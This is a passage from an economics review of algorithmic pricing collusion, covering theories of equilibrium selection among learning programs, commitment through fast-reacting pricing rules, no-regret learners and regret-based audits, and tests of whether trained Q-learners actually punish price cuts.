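- The learning rate is γ/n when a program updates an entry of its table for the nth time.
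- In period t, each program explores with probability γ/t.

If γ is small enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as desired, the equilibrium price keeps the highest Q-value in every state forever. The programs' discounted profits are also close to their equilibrium profits.

The proof limits the errors that exploration causes. When a rival explores, the program receives a misleading profit, which moves one of its Q-values away from the correct value. But exploration is so rare that many accurate profits will probably correct this error before another misleading one arrives. As long as they do, no Q-value is off by more than half the gap, so the ranking of prices doesn't change.

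Programs that start within a quarter of the gap already rank the equilibrium price first in every state, so the theorem shows only that they keep an equilibrium, not that they find one. Such local results still matter because several programs learning at once can cycle or behave chaotically, and guarantees that hold from any starting point exist only for limited classes of games. An equilibrium that programs abandoned after the slightest disturbance would be unlikely to last. The theorem rules out such instability for strict equilibria when learning and exploration are slow enough.

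In the two-price market with δ = 0.95, the gap for win-stay, lose-shift is about 0.078, while the Q-values lie between 6.4 and 6.75. The starting values must therefore be correct to within about 0.3 percent. For the proof to guarantee with 95 percent probability that the equilibrium is permanent, γ must be roughly one millionth. The chance that either program explores in a million periods is then below 1 in 10,000, and after a million updates a Q-value still consists almost entirely of its starting value. The proof uses generous safety margins, so the equilibrium may well survive much faster learning, but the theorem does not establish that.

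The same argument applies to the competitive equilibrium. Like the trigger strategy, always low is strict, with a gap of about 0.105. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an inherent feature of learning by several programs, but their theorem gives no reason to expect it more often than competition. They leave open the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, which would settle the question. The basin is the set of starting points from which the programs end up at that equilibrium, and its relative size can serve as a measure of how likely the equilibrium is.

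They prove a similar theorem for gradient methods, which keep a probability for each strategy and shift it towards strategies that earn more. Programs that use these methods play the whole repeated game many times, and δ is the chance that a game continues for another period. If the programs start close enough to a strict equilibrium and take small enough steps, they converge to it with high probability, though their strategies may still differ from it off path, because behaviour in situations that never arise doesn't affect profit.

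*Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for a different learning rule, smooth fictitious play. Each player forecasts the others' behaviour from their past actions and usually chooses the best reply. The theorem holds if the players have enough memory and patience and their replies are accurate enough. It applies to potential games, in which the change in a single function equals what any player gains by changing its own action. The two-price market is such a game, and its function is 0 when both firms price high, 0.0304 when one prices low and 0.1353 when both do. The theorem covers every feasible payoff above the guaranteed level, so it too does not determine which equilibrium learning selects.

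### Replacing the algorithm with a differential equation

To narrow the choice, Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, asks which equilibria are stable under learning. The programs in this model are actor-critic learners, like those of Frick, but they choose quantities in a Cournot market. After each period, a program adjusts its output in each state s:

new output(s) = old output(s) + αₜ·[estimated best reply(s) − old output(s) + random shift]

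The step size αₜ shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that the program can still travel any distance but fast enough that the random shifts average out. Possnig also assumes that the estimated best replies become accurate over time. In the long run, the programs' strategies ρ then closely follow the differential equation

dρ/dt = B(ρ) − ρ,

where B(ρ) is each firm's best reply to its rival's current strategy. Every equilibrium is a resting point of this equation, since there B(ρ) = ρ. If a resting point is stable, so that nearby strategies move back towards it, the programs converge to it with positive probability. If it is unstable, they never do, because random shifts keep pushing them off it and their best replies then carry them further away. The programs may also cycle without reaching any equilibrium, so Possnig warns that the folk theorem does not fully describe what they can earn.

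In Waltman and Kaymak's market, for example, the price is 40 minus total output and each unit costs 4. A firm's best reply to a rival's output y is (36 − y)/2, so each firm's Nash output is 12. If both firms produce 14, each one's best reply is 11, so both reduce their output. Without memory, the firms approach 12 from any starting point.

Memory can change this. Suppose that the price also varies randomly and that both programs observe a state that is either A or B. Producing 12 in both states is still an equilibrium, but Possnig shows that it is unstable exactly when

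|BR′ + ζ·u₂/u₁₁| > 1.

In this example, the slope of the one-period best reply, BR′, is −1/2. One more unit of the rival's output changes the firm's profit by u₂ = −12, and the curvature of profit in the firm's own output is u₁₁ = −2. The condition for instability becomes |−0.5 + 6ζ| > 1, so the Nash output is stable when ζ is between about −0.08 and 0.25.

ζ depends on what the state records. It equals δ times the combined effect of one more unit of output on the probabilities of moving from A to B and from B to A, divided by a factor that is 1 when those two probabilities add up to 1. If the state records only whether the last price was high or low, extra output makes one move more likely and the other less likely by the same amount. These effects cancel, so ζ is zero and the Nash output is stable.

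Possnig compares this with a "direction-switching" state, which changes after a low price and stays the same after a high one. With this state, extra output makes both moves more likely. With δ = 0.95 and an even chance of a low price, the Nash output in the example is unstable if one more unit of output raises that chance by more than 13 percentage points. If price variation is normally distributed, this happens when its standard deviation is below about 3, compared with an average price of 16.

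The instability arises because firms want to leave the less profitable state. If a rival produces slightly more in state A, a firm earns less there than in state B. The firm can leave A sooner by producing more, which makes a low price more likely. In B it produces less to stay there. The difference in output can grow until firms restrict output in B and flood the market in A. A low price then ends the restriction, which resumes only after flooding has produced another low price. Win-stay, lose-shift has nearly the same structure, because after a price cut both firms must price low together before they return to the high price.

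Possnig proves that, for a class of markets and sufficiently patient firms, a suitable direction-switching state makes the Nash output unstable and allows a collusive equilibrium of this kind. Whether the programs can learn that equilibrium depends on a separate stability condition. In the same markets, if the state records only whether the last price was high or low, always producing the Nash output is the only symmetric equilibrium. An earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) includes a simulation in which programs that start close to the Nash output move close to a collusive equilibrium.

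*Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the approach to firms that set prices and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for programs to learn Nash equilibria. The outcome again depends jointly on what the programs monitor and on market conditions. The paper uses its results to evaluate two policies: limiting the data that algorithms may use and encouraging competition among suppliers of pricing software.

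This gives the selection view a testable claim that the same firms in the same market may compete or collude depending on how their programs summarise the past. But in the 2024 model, whoever sets up the programs chooses that summary. The programs of Calvano and colleagues instead record both firms' actual prices and must learn which of 225 states should trigger a low price.

### Exploring less when profits are high

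*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, by Hanzhang Wang and Manxi Wu, goes further and identifies the equilibria that learning favours. Each firm in their October 2026 paper holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays a nearly best reply to it. The firms keep their strategies fixed for a long stretch of periods, called an epoch. At the end, each firm may test its belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but still draws a new one with probability

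ξ^f(V).

Here ξ is a small number between 0 and 1, V is the discounted profit the firm expects under its belief, and f is an increasing function. The more a firm expects to earn, the less it explores.

Suppose δ = 0.95, ξ = 0.1 and f(V) = V in the two-price market. Two firms that always price low each expect 0.2229/0.05 ≈ 4.46, so a firm whose belief passes the test explores with a probability of about 1 in 29,000. Two firms that always price high each expect 6.75, and the probability falls to about 1 in 5.6 million. The firms are therefore about 200 times as likely to leave the competitive equilibrium as the high-price one. With ξ = 0.01, the ratio is almost 40,000.

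One firm can unsettle any equilibrium by exploring. Its new belief may lead it to a strategy that contradicts the other firms' beliefs, so that their tests fail and they draw new beliefs too. The firms can then reach any equilibrium. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends mainly on the firm most likely to explore. If all firms use the same f, this is the firm with the lowest expected profit. Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that make this lowest expected profit as high as possible. If one firm explores more readily than others at the same profit, learning can favour equilibria that are better for that firm.

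In repeated Cournot competition, this rule favours collusion whenever some collusive equilibrium gives every firm more than the Nash profit. Wang and Wu construct one with a punishment of fixed length. In the example above, two firms that produce 9 units each earn 162. A firm can earn 182 for one period by producing 13 units, a gain of 20. If both firms then produce the Nash output for one period, the cheating firm loses 18, which is too little to deter cheating. Two periods of punishment are enough if δ is above 2/3, but the firms must then remember two periods.

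If firms are patient enough, remember enough, observe rivals' output accurately enough and use suitable learning settings, every stochastically stable outcome gives each firm more than the lowest profit any firm earns at the Nash outputs. Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions. If the firms also have identical costs, and producing equal amounts maximises their joint profit, each firm's profit can come arbitrarily close to its share of the monopoly profit. The competitive equilibrium still exists, but the firms spend almost no time there when exploration is very rare.

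Longer memory cannot reduce the lowest expected profit that learning selects. A firm that remembers three periods can ignore the oldest and play any strategy it could have played with two, so every earlier equilibrium remains available and better ones may appear. Actual profits can fall slightly, because the firms' beliefs are not exact. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes. With two firms and fifteen prices, extending memory from one period to two increases the number of states from 225 to 50,625.

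Selection may also be very slow. In the two-price example with ξ = 0.1, firms would typically stay in the competitive equilibrium for more than 10,000 epochs. Each epoch would have to be long enough that the tests give a wrong result less than once in 100 trillion times, since the proof requires errors to be much rarer than exploration.

### How closely the assumed rules match the simulations

All three approaches depart from the usual simulations, in different ways:

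| | How programs learn | When they explore | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Fixed learning rate, 0.025 to 0.25 | At random, often at first and then ever less | Own profit, past prices |
| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues (Q-learning) | Learning rate shrinks with each update | At random, rarely from the start | Own profit, past actions |
| Possnig | Small steps towards an increasingly accurate best reply | Through small random shifts in strategy | Enough to estimate best replies accurately |
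| Wang and Wu | A new belief replaces the old one all at once | Less when expected profit is high | How profits and states depend on actions |

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues study the same basic algorithm as the simulations, but their programs start near an equilibrium. In the simulations, programs begin by pricing mostly at random, and den Boer and colleagues and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that many never reach an equilibrium. Defenders of the selection view can reply that approximate equilibrium is enough. The main experiment of Calvano and colleagues fits this reply, since programs lost very little by not playing best replies, but it doesn't show that learning in those simulations favours collusive equilibria.

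Wang and Wu give a reason for such a preference, but it depends on a mechanism that standard Q-learning lacks. Under ε-greedy exploration, a program experiments equally often whether its profits are high or low. Under the temperature rule, a program with high profits may still explore often if two prices look almost equally good. Optimistic initialization comes closer because programs then abandon unprofitable prices sooner than profitable ones. But those programs never test beliefs about their rivals, and they can settle on prices that are not an equilibrium. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method requires a model of the market and coordinated epochs and restarts, and becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

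*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schafer, 2026) connects selection with ordinary Q-learning more directly, by measuring how well each equilibrium withstands random moves. It reports that this stability predicts how much time programs spend at high prices when exploration continues.

### Learners without memory

The selection view cannot explain high prices among learners without memory or patience, because they have no collusive equilibrium for learning to select. In the Cournot and two-price markets, their only equilibrium is the Nash outcome. Possnig's theory predicts that programs with a single state reach the Nash output with probability 1.

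Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless Q-learners nevertheless kept their output well below the Nash level. *Naive algorithmic collusion* proves that bandit algorithms can also consistently learn to collude.

The conflict arises from the assumption that estimated best replies become accurate. Possnig's programs eventually estimate correctly what every output would earn against the rival's current strategy, so they eventually find any profitable deviation. Banchio and Mantegazza also replaced their algorithms with a differential equation, but theirs keeps the unequal speeds at which a Q-learner learns about different actions. It therefore has a cooperative resting point that is not an equilibrium of the game.

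The selection view would fit the nearly competitive prices that Calvano and colleagues found when they removed memory or patience if it were limited to patient programs with memory. But high prices among such programs are not enough to show that learning has selected a collusive equilibrium, because the errors that keep prices high among memoryless learners may persist when the same algorithm gains memory.

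## The view that a fixed pricing algorithm is a commitment

In several models, once a firm commits to a pricing rule, its rival's most profitable reply is a high price, even if the rival knows exactly what undercutting earns and cares only about current profit. On this view, high prices arise because firms choose rules as well as prices, and the Nash price of the stage game need not be an equilibrium of that larger game. Firms do not have to threaten a price war or fail to learn for prices to be high.

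### How a fast reaction removes the gain from undercutting

Suppose that in the two-price market firm 1 uses a program that matches firm 2's price within an hour. Firm 2 sets its price once a day and cares only about that day's profit. If both start the day at the high price, firm 2 earns 0.3375 by staying there. If it undercuts, it earns 0.3679 for one hour and 0.2229 for the other 23, an average of 0.229, which is about a third less than it would earn at the high price.

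Firm 2 would even raise its price from the competitive level. If both firms start at the low price and firm 2 switches to the high one, it earns only 0.1180 for an hour. Firm 1 then matches the increase, and firm 2's average for the day is 0.328, compared with 0.2229 if it had stayed low. A short-sighted firm always prices low when both firms move at the same time, but here firm 1 reacts before the day is over.

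The program does not need to be this fast. Undercutting is unprofitable if firm 1 reacts within about 19 hours, so that its low price applies for the remaining 21 percent of the day. This share equals the trigger strategy's critical discount factor of 0.21, because matching acts like a punishment that arrives within the period. The example therefore does not require patient firms, but firm 1 still responds to price cuts.

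For high prices to last, firm 1 must also leave its program unchanged. While firm 2 charges the high price, firm 1 could earn 0.3679 by pricing low, and if firm 2 expected that, it would price low as well.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two did so only early on Sunday mornings. After one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed that product's price 13 and 34 percent more often than usual over the next three days. Identical products cost the least at the fastest retailer, about 10 percent more at the daily retailer, and about 30 percent more at the weekly ones.

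In their model, the faster firm always charges its best reply to the slower firm's current price. The best reply to a higher price is a higher price, so the slower firm can raise its price knowing that the faster one will partly follow. Neither firm punishes the other, and the faster firm never acts against its immediate interest. Both prices end up above the Nash price, and the faster firm charges the lower of the two, as in the data.

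When Brown and MacKay fitted the model to the five retailers, it implied a modest effect, with prices 5 percent higher and profits 10 percent higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model being correct. The retailers' prices could differ for other reasons, such as having different customers, although shipping and distribution costs did not explain most of the differences.

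Prices rise much further when a firm combines speed with a lasting commitment, as Brown and MacKay (2025) show in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. In their example, a firm sells 1 − 0.75p + 0.5r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's, and production costs nothing. The Nash price is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Firm 1 has an algorithm, while firm 2 maximises its profit in the current period. The table gives firm 1's price first:

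| | Firm 1 can change its rule every period | Firm 1 never changes its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has no speed advantage | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.14 and 1.05 |
| Firm 1 reacts instantly | 1.05 and 1.14 | 1.93 and 2.15 |

In the last case, firm 1's rule is to charge 1.93 if firm 2 charges 2.15, and otherwise to charge its best reply to firm 2's price. Firm 2 earns 0.76 at 2.15 and could earn no more at any other price. Firm 1 earns 1.21, more than the 1.00 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price. The example shows that high prices do not require two patient firms. It does not show that high prices are possible without threats, because firm 1's rule includes an explicit punishment.

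Firm 2 does not have to understand the rule. Suppose it knows nothing about firm 1 and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises its profit. If firm 1 matches every change instantly, firm 2 loses only 0.25 units of sales for each unit by which it raises its price, instead of 0.75, so it raises its price to 2. The sellers in Hansen and colleagues' model underestimated how sensitive customers were because their price experiments happened to coincide, but firm 2's low estimate is accurate for as long as firm 1 keeps its rule.

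Even a rule that always undercuts a rival can raise prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program charges $3 less than its rival in a market where the competitive price is $15. If demand has the linear form above, scaled so that the Nash price is $15, the rival earns the most by charging $27, and the retailer then charges $24. The rival cannot win customers back with a lower price because the gap stays at $3.

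Pricing rules can produce absurd prices when firms choose them without considering how the rules will interact. Brown and MacKay recall two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by about 27 percent, until it reached nearly $24 million.

### When both firms choose rules

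If both firms use algorithms, each firm's choice of algorithm affects which one the other will choose later. In Bruno Salcedo's 2015 model of this, firms occasionally get the chance to revise their algorithms after working out what the rival is using. Rohit Lamba and Sergey Zhuk note in *Pricing with algorithms* that Salcedo's main result holds in a limiting case in which firms almost never get such a chance, which they consider unrealistic. Their own model allows revisions at any average rate.

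Lamba and Zhuk's algorithms choose a price based only on the rival's current price. With two prices, there are four possible rules: always price low, always price high, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. The algorithms react so quickly that only the prices they settle on matter for profit. Each firm must keep its rule until its next chance to revise it, which comes at a random time.

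Suppose firm 1 has chosen "always low" and firm 2 can now revise its rule. Firm 2 earns 0.2229 for now whether it also chooses "always low" or matches firm 1's price, because both rules produce low prices. But matching changes what firm 1 will do at its next opportunity. Against a firm that matches, firm 1 can earn either 0.2229 with both prices low or 0.3375 with both high. It cannot keep the 0.3679 from undercutting, because firm 2 reacts almost immediately. Firm 1 therefore moves to the high price by choosing to match as well, since "always high" would give firm 2 a reason to undercut it. Firm 2 gained from matching without giving anything up, so both firms always pricing low is not an equilibrium.

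This differs from the ordinary repeated game, in which always pricing low is an equilibrium at every discount factor. For logit demand, *Pricing with algorithms* proves that the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome when there are two prices. With more prices, both firms earn more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium, and at least one eventually earns close to its monopoly profit or more.

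These results cover only equilibria in which a firm's choice depends on the rival's current algorithm and not on earlier events. If firms can also respond to history, there are many more equilibria, including some with low prices. The model therefore avoids the folk theorem's ambiguity partly by restricting firms' strategies.

### A seller that ignores its rival

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* goes further and makes one seller's prices independent of what the other does. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to produce. In each round, a buyer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is 1, and competition would push the price close to 0.

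One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns on average at least as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other seller, the optimizer, draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution.

Suppose the optimizer picks a price between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. If the learner charges p, it undercuts the optimizer with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at 0.5, so the learner must eventually charge about 0.5 in almost every round. A lower price would win more sales but earn less overall. The optimizer sells in half the rounds, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, even though the optimizer's prices don't depend on the learner's.

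A better distribution raises the price further. Suppose the optimizer charges more than p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. The learner earns p × c/p = c at any of these prices, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes it prefer a price just below 1. The optimizer then sells whenever its price is lower and earns c·ln(1/c) on average. Its average earnings are highest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* found nearly the same values numerically for lists of up to 200 prices.

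Any optimizer that does at least as well as random pricing leaves both sellers with a fixed share of the monopoly profit, even if it does not find this exact distribution. If the optimizer earns an average of c, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8, allowing for ties, by charging c/2 throughout, so its no-regret guarantee means it earns at least that much. The proven share is very small, however, and the figure of 0.74 comes from the calculations for the best distribution.

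The arrangement can also be an equilibrium between algorithms. This requires the learner to have no swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If the optimizer uses its best distribution against such a learner, neither seller could gain much by choosing any other algorithm at the start. The optimizer also ignores the learner's prices, and the learner only tries to earn as much as it can, so the high prices seem to fit neither of Calvano and colleagues' categories, punishment and failure to optimise.

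But whether the example involves a threat depends on what counts as one. When the learner charges just under 1, the optimizer could earn almost 1 in that round by slightly undercutting it, far more than its average of 0.37. It does not do this in every round because the learner would respond by lowering its price. This response deters undercutting much as a punishment would, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The argument does not extend to two short-sighted sellers, because the optimizer has to care about later rounds.

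High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) show in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that if one seller in any equilibrium of a repeated pricing game with N sellers switches to a no-regret strategy, and its profit was no higher than the median, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers. With many sellers, that seller's original profit is small. If prices stayed high after the switch, it would earn more by undercutting, but in equilibrium it cannot gain by switching. However, prices can stay high if the other sellers notice the switch and adjust their strategies.

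### What low regret allows

When both sellers use no-regret algorithms, the outcome depends on which kind they use. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that no-regret algorithms can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market with logit demand, no production costs and customers who always buy from one of the two sellers. The Nash price in this market is 2, and there is no upper limit on what a monopolist could charge.

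For example, suppose both sellers charge 3 in 90 percent of rounds and 27 in the other 10 percent, always at the same time. Each serves half the market and earns 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 13.5 = 2.70 on average, compared with 1 at the Nash price. A seller could undercut profitably in any single round, but regret compares its profit only with that of one price charged in every round:

| Seller's price | Average profit |
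|---|---|
| 3 or 27, together with the rival | 2.70 |
| Always 2.6, close to the best reply to 3 | 1.66 |
| Always 23.9, close to the best reply to 27 | 2.29 |

A price that does well when the rival charges 3 gives up profit when the rival charges 27, while a price that does well against 27 sells almost nothing against 3. Neither seller therefore has any regret. Each does have swap regret, since charging 23.9 whenever it now charges 27 would raise its profit in those rounds from 13.5 to 22.9.

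The proof shows that some no-regret algorithms can produce such a pattern, but it does not show that the common ones do. Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard no-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, for a million periods in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. Both ended at the competitive price.

These algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose a price if another would clearly have earned more on average in the past. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves that two sellers using mean-based no-regret algorithms reach competitive prices in the market it models. They first abandon the highest price, because a slightly lower one would have earned more. Once both have done so, they abandon the next-highest price for the same reason, and so on down the list. The bound on how long this takes grows so fast with the number of prices that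 it is of little use for real markets, but the simulations suggest the process can be much quicker.

Nisan and Zerah show that a weaker requirement, avoiding dominated prices, is enough. A domination-avoiding algorithm almost never chooses a price if some other price would have earned more in nearly every past round. Domination-avoiding algorithms include all mean-based algorithms, all algorithms without swap regret, and some common versions of multiplicative weights that are not mean-based because their learning rate falls over time.

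In the test market of Calvano and colleagues, the highest permitted price is 1.97, and the best reply to it is about 1.68. A seller therefore earns more at 1.68 than at any higher price, whatever its rival charges. Two domination-avoiding programs eventually stop charging more than 1.68. The best reply to 1.68 is about 1.56, so they next stop charging more than 1.56. The limit then falls to 1.51, to 1.49 and on towards the Nash price of 1.473. When sellers choose from a list of separate prices, the theorem guarantees that the programs end up within two steps of the Nash price.

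Giving these algorithms memory does not change the result if they learn separately for each remembered situation and still evaluate prices by immediate profit. Nisan and Zerah argue that the theorem does not apply to Q-learners because they also count future profit and may avoid a price cut that leads to a less profitable state. Future profit cannot explain the high prices set by Asker and colleagues' programs, which counted only immediate profit. Those programs violated the domination-avoiding condition because they had no information about what other prices would have earned.

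### Testing for regret

Swap regret may give regulators a way to test whether a firm's pricing is competitive. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews audits that Hartline proposed with Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang in 2024 and refined in 2025. An auditor uses market data to estimate how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each of its prices with another. If this amount shrinks towards zero over time, the seller's behaviour counts as competitive. The auditor does not need the source code, and a seller can pass regardless of what its rivals do.

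The test needs data on what other prices would have earned, so the seller must sometimes experiment. In the 2024 version, halving either the minimum rate of experimentation or the amount of regret that the test must detect quadruples the number of rounds required. If the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, the method uses the cost at which the seller's regret would be lowest, which can hide high prices. In the logit test market, two firms with a unit cost of 1 that always charge the monopoly price of 1.925 look like competitive firms with a unit cost of about 1.53. Hartline reports that, for this reason, the audit missed some high prices in a Q-learning simulation.

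An audit of both sellers would still detect the arrangement in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. The learner would pass, but the optimizer would fail, because it could have earned almost 1 per round by always slightly undercutting the learner's prices. The regret calculation holds those prices fixed, even though the learner would have responded to the undercutting. For the same reason, a firm that keeps its price high under a trigger strategy has regret even though undercutting would lower its long-run profit. Failing the audit is therefore evidence that pricing is not competitive in the stage game, but it does not show whether the firm is making a mistake or acting in its own long-run interest.

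### The designers' own game

Firms also commit themselves when they decide how an algorithm will learn. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats this decision as a game between two designers. Each chooses a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, with ten possible values for each. The researchers simulated all one million pairs of designs, 40 times each. In every simulation, the programs competed for 40,000 rounds in a market where the cheaper seller serves all customers. Each designer's payoff was its program's average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning.

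Only one pair of designs was an equilibrium, in which neither designer could gain by changing its settings alone. Both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. With these settings, prices fluctuated and averaged only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs where neither designer could earn more without the other earning less, the two designs differed. One program learned fast, explored often and gave future profits a lot of weight. The other had low settings for all three and earned more.

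Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the steady high prices in earlier experiments would require designers to coordinate their settings. But the designers in their analysis could not choose an exploration rate that fades over time, which many of those experiments used. A firm that first trains its program in a simulation would also avoid much of the cost of exploring, so it might prefer other settings.

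The designers also could not choose a rule such as matching a rival's price. In Lamba and Zhuk's model they can, and with two possible prices and logit demand, the firms end up charging the monopoly price. Commitment alone therefore does not guarantee high prices. Prices also depend on which commitments a firm can make and how quickly its algorithm reacts.

### Whether firms can know and trust each other's algorithms

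In *Pricing with algorithms*, a firm discovers its rival's rule by trying each price once and watching the response, which takes fifteen quick trials if there are fifteen prices. This works because the rule depends only on the current price. If the rule depended on both firms' last prices, the firm would have to test 225 states, and a program that is still learning may change its responses during the test.

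Other models require less knowledge. The optimizer in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* only has to earn as much as random pricing would. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a naive rival can be led to a high price without knowing that it faces an algorithm, but the pricing rule must stay in place long enough for the rival to learn which prices are profitable.

A rival's trust that a firm will keep its pricing rule matters most when keeping it means giving up profit. In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, the faster firm charges its best reply, so the slower firm has no reason to doubt that it will keep doing so. In the 2025 example, prices of 1.93 and 2.15 require firm 1 to keep its rule even though it could earn more for a while by changing it. If it can change the rule every period, prices fall to 1.05 and 1.14. Brown and MacKay argue that such commitments are realistic because firms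 rarely rewrite their pricing rules, and software vendors advertise programs that clients can set up and then forget. But a firm that rarely changes its rule may still do so if the gain is large enough. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not know which algorithms companies use.

In the usual Q-learning experiments, both programs keep changing while they learn, so neither faces a fixed rule. The commitment view applies to these experiments only after training, and only if the firms install the trained programs and leave them unchanged.

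## Does the prospect of punishment keep the prices high?

Once two trained programs stop learning, each follows a fixed pricing rule, so a researcher can calculate the most that either could earn against the other. This calculation distinguishes between the first two explanations. Any deviation should reduce a program's profit if the prospect of punishment keeps prices high, but some deviation should be profitable if the programs have merely failed to learn that undercutting pays.

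The impulse-response test covers only one kind of deviation, in which a program cuts its price for one period and then goes back to its learned strategy. A firm that planned ahead would not have to go back. Suppose that two programs in the fifteen-price market have settled at 1.78 and follow these invented strategies:

- After one of them cuts its price from 1.78, both charge 1.54.
- After both have charged 1.54, the rival charges 1.82 and the program charges 1.78. Both then return to 1.78.
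- If the program charges 1.62 while the rival charges 1.82, the rival charges 1.82 again. This entry in the rival's table is a mistake left over from early training.

The program's profits then depend on what it does after the cut:

| Period | Keeps charging 1.78 | Cuts to 1.62 once, then follows its learned strategy | Cuts to 1.62, then exploits the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
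| 2 | 0.323 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.344 | 0.372 |
| Each later period | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.372 |
| Discounted total, δ = 0.95 | 6.46 | 6.44 | 7.30 |

The single cut loses 0.3 percent, so the impulse-response test would record an effective punishment. The longer plan gains 13 percent.

### The best deviation against a frozen rival

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched for such plans in 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, which they trained for two million periods in the market of Calvano and colleagues. They then switched off learning and exploration.

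The original evidence of punishment held up. After one algorithm was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs later returned to their earlier prices. On average, the cut raised profit by 0.035 in the period when it happened and reduced later discounted profit by 0.208. It was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

A program whose partner's strategy is frozen faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states. Each price earns a known profit and leads to a known next state, so the researchers could calculate the best price in every state exactly. Charging these prices raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by 94 percent in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply.

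Against a rival that always charged 1.78, a program could gain about 10 percent by undercutting it in every period. So the trained rivals were, on average, easier to exploit than a rival that never retaliates. This is possible because a program can steer its rival to prices above the one they had settled on, as in the invented example. Part of the average gain may also come from pairs with unequal prices, in which one program earned less to begin with.

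Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that retaliation deters only "the deviation no optimizer would choose", and that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations. They do not deny that retaliation may stabilise prices against simpler deviations. A Q-learner explores by picking one random price and then usually resuming its strategy, and retaliation makes that kind of deviation unprofitable. Retaliation could therefore keep a learning program from drifting towards lower prices even though it would not deter a firm that had worked out its best reply.

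### Why an earlier test found almost no gain

The results seem to contradict those of Calvano and colleagues, who found that the programs played best replies to each other on the path of play in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss was only 0.2 percent. They concluded that even the cleverest opponent could gain very little by exploiting a trained program.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the two calculations measure different things. In their reading, the earlier one tests whether a program could gain by changing a single price on the settled path and then following its own learned strategy. The original description partly supports this reading. Calvano and colleagues write that the true Q-values solve a system of linear equations, which is correct only if the program's later prices are already fixed. If the program could choose the best price in every later state,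 the equations would contain a maximum and would not be linear. But in the same passage they describe the result as a best response to the rival's strategy, which suggests that they did let the program choose its later prices. If so, the two results conflict.

Both results can be right if the calculation was the narrower one. A strategy is a best reply only if no single price change would raise profit in any state that a deviation could lead to, and the settled path usually covers just one or two of the 225 states. Across all states, Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8 percent. That is small for one change, but a program that improved its price in every period could gain up to twenty times as much at δ = 0.95, or 36 percent. The 0.2 percent figure would then be little indication of whether a longer plan of undercutting would fail.

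The training also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods whether or not the strategies had settled, and they restarted each pair from random prices every 10,000 periods. To check whether these differences mattered, they trained five more pairs without restarts until the strategies met the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five pairs, and the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. That gain is smaller than in the main experiment, but it is about what a firm would gain against a rival that never reacts. Five pairs are too few to establish the typical gain.

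Other evidence suggests that programs can learn effective punishment. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that equilibria sustained by punishment exist, although programs reached them very slowly and often not at all. Frick found that actor-critic programs made a forced price cut unprofitable in 36 percent of cases, and describes the strategies in those cases as mutual best responses. But that figure covers only one-period deviations, so a different deviation might still have been profitable.

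### Why training does not reveal the better plan

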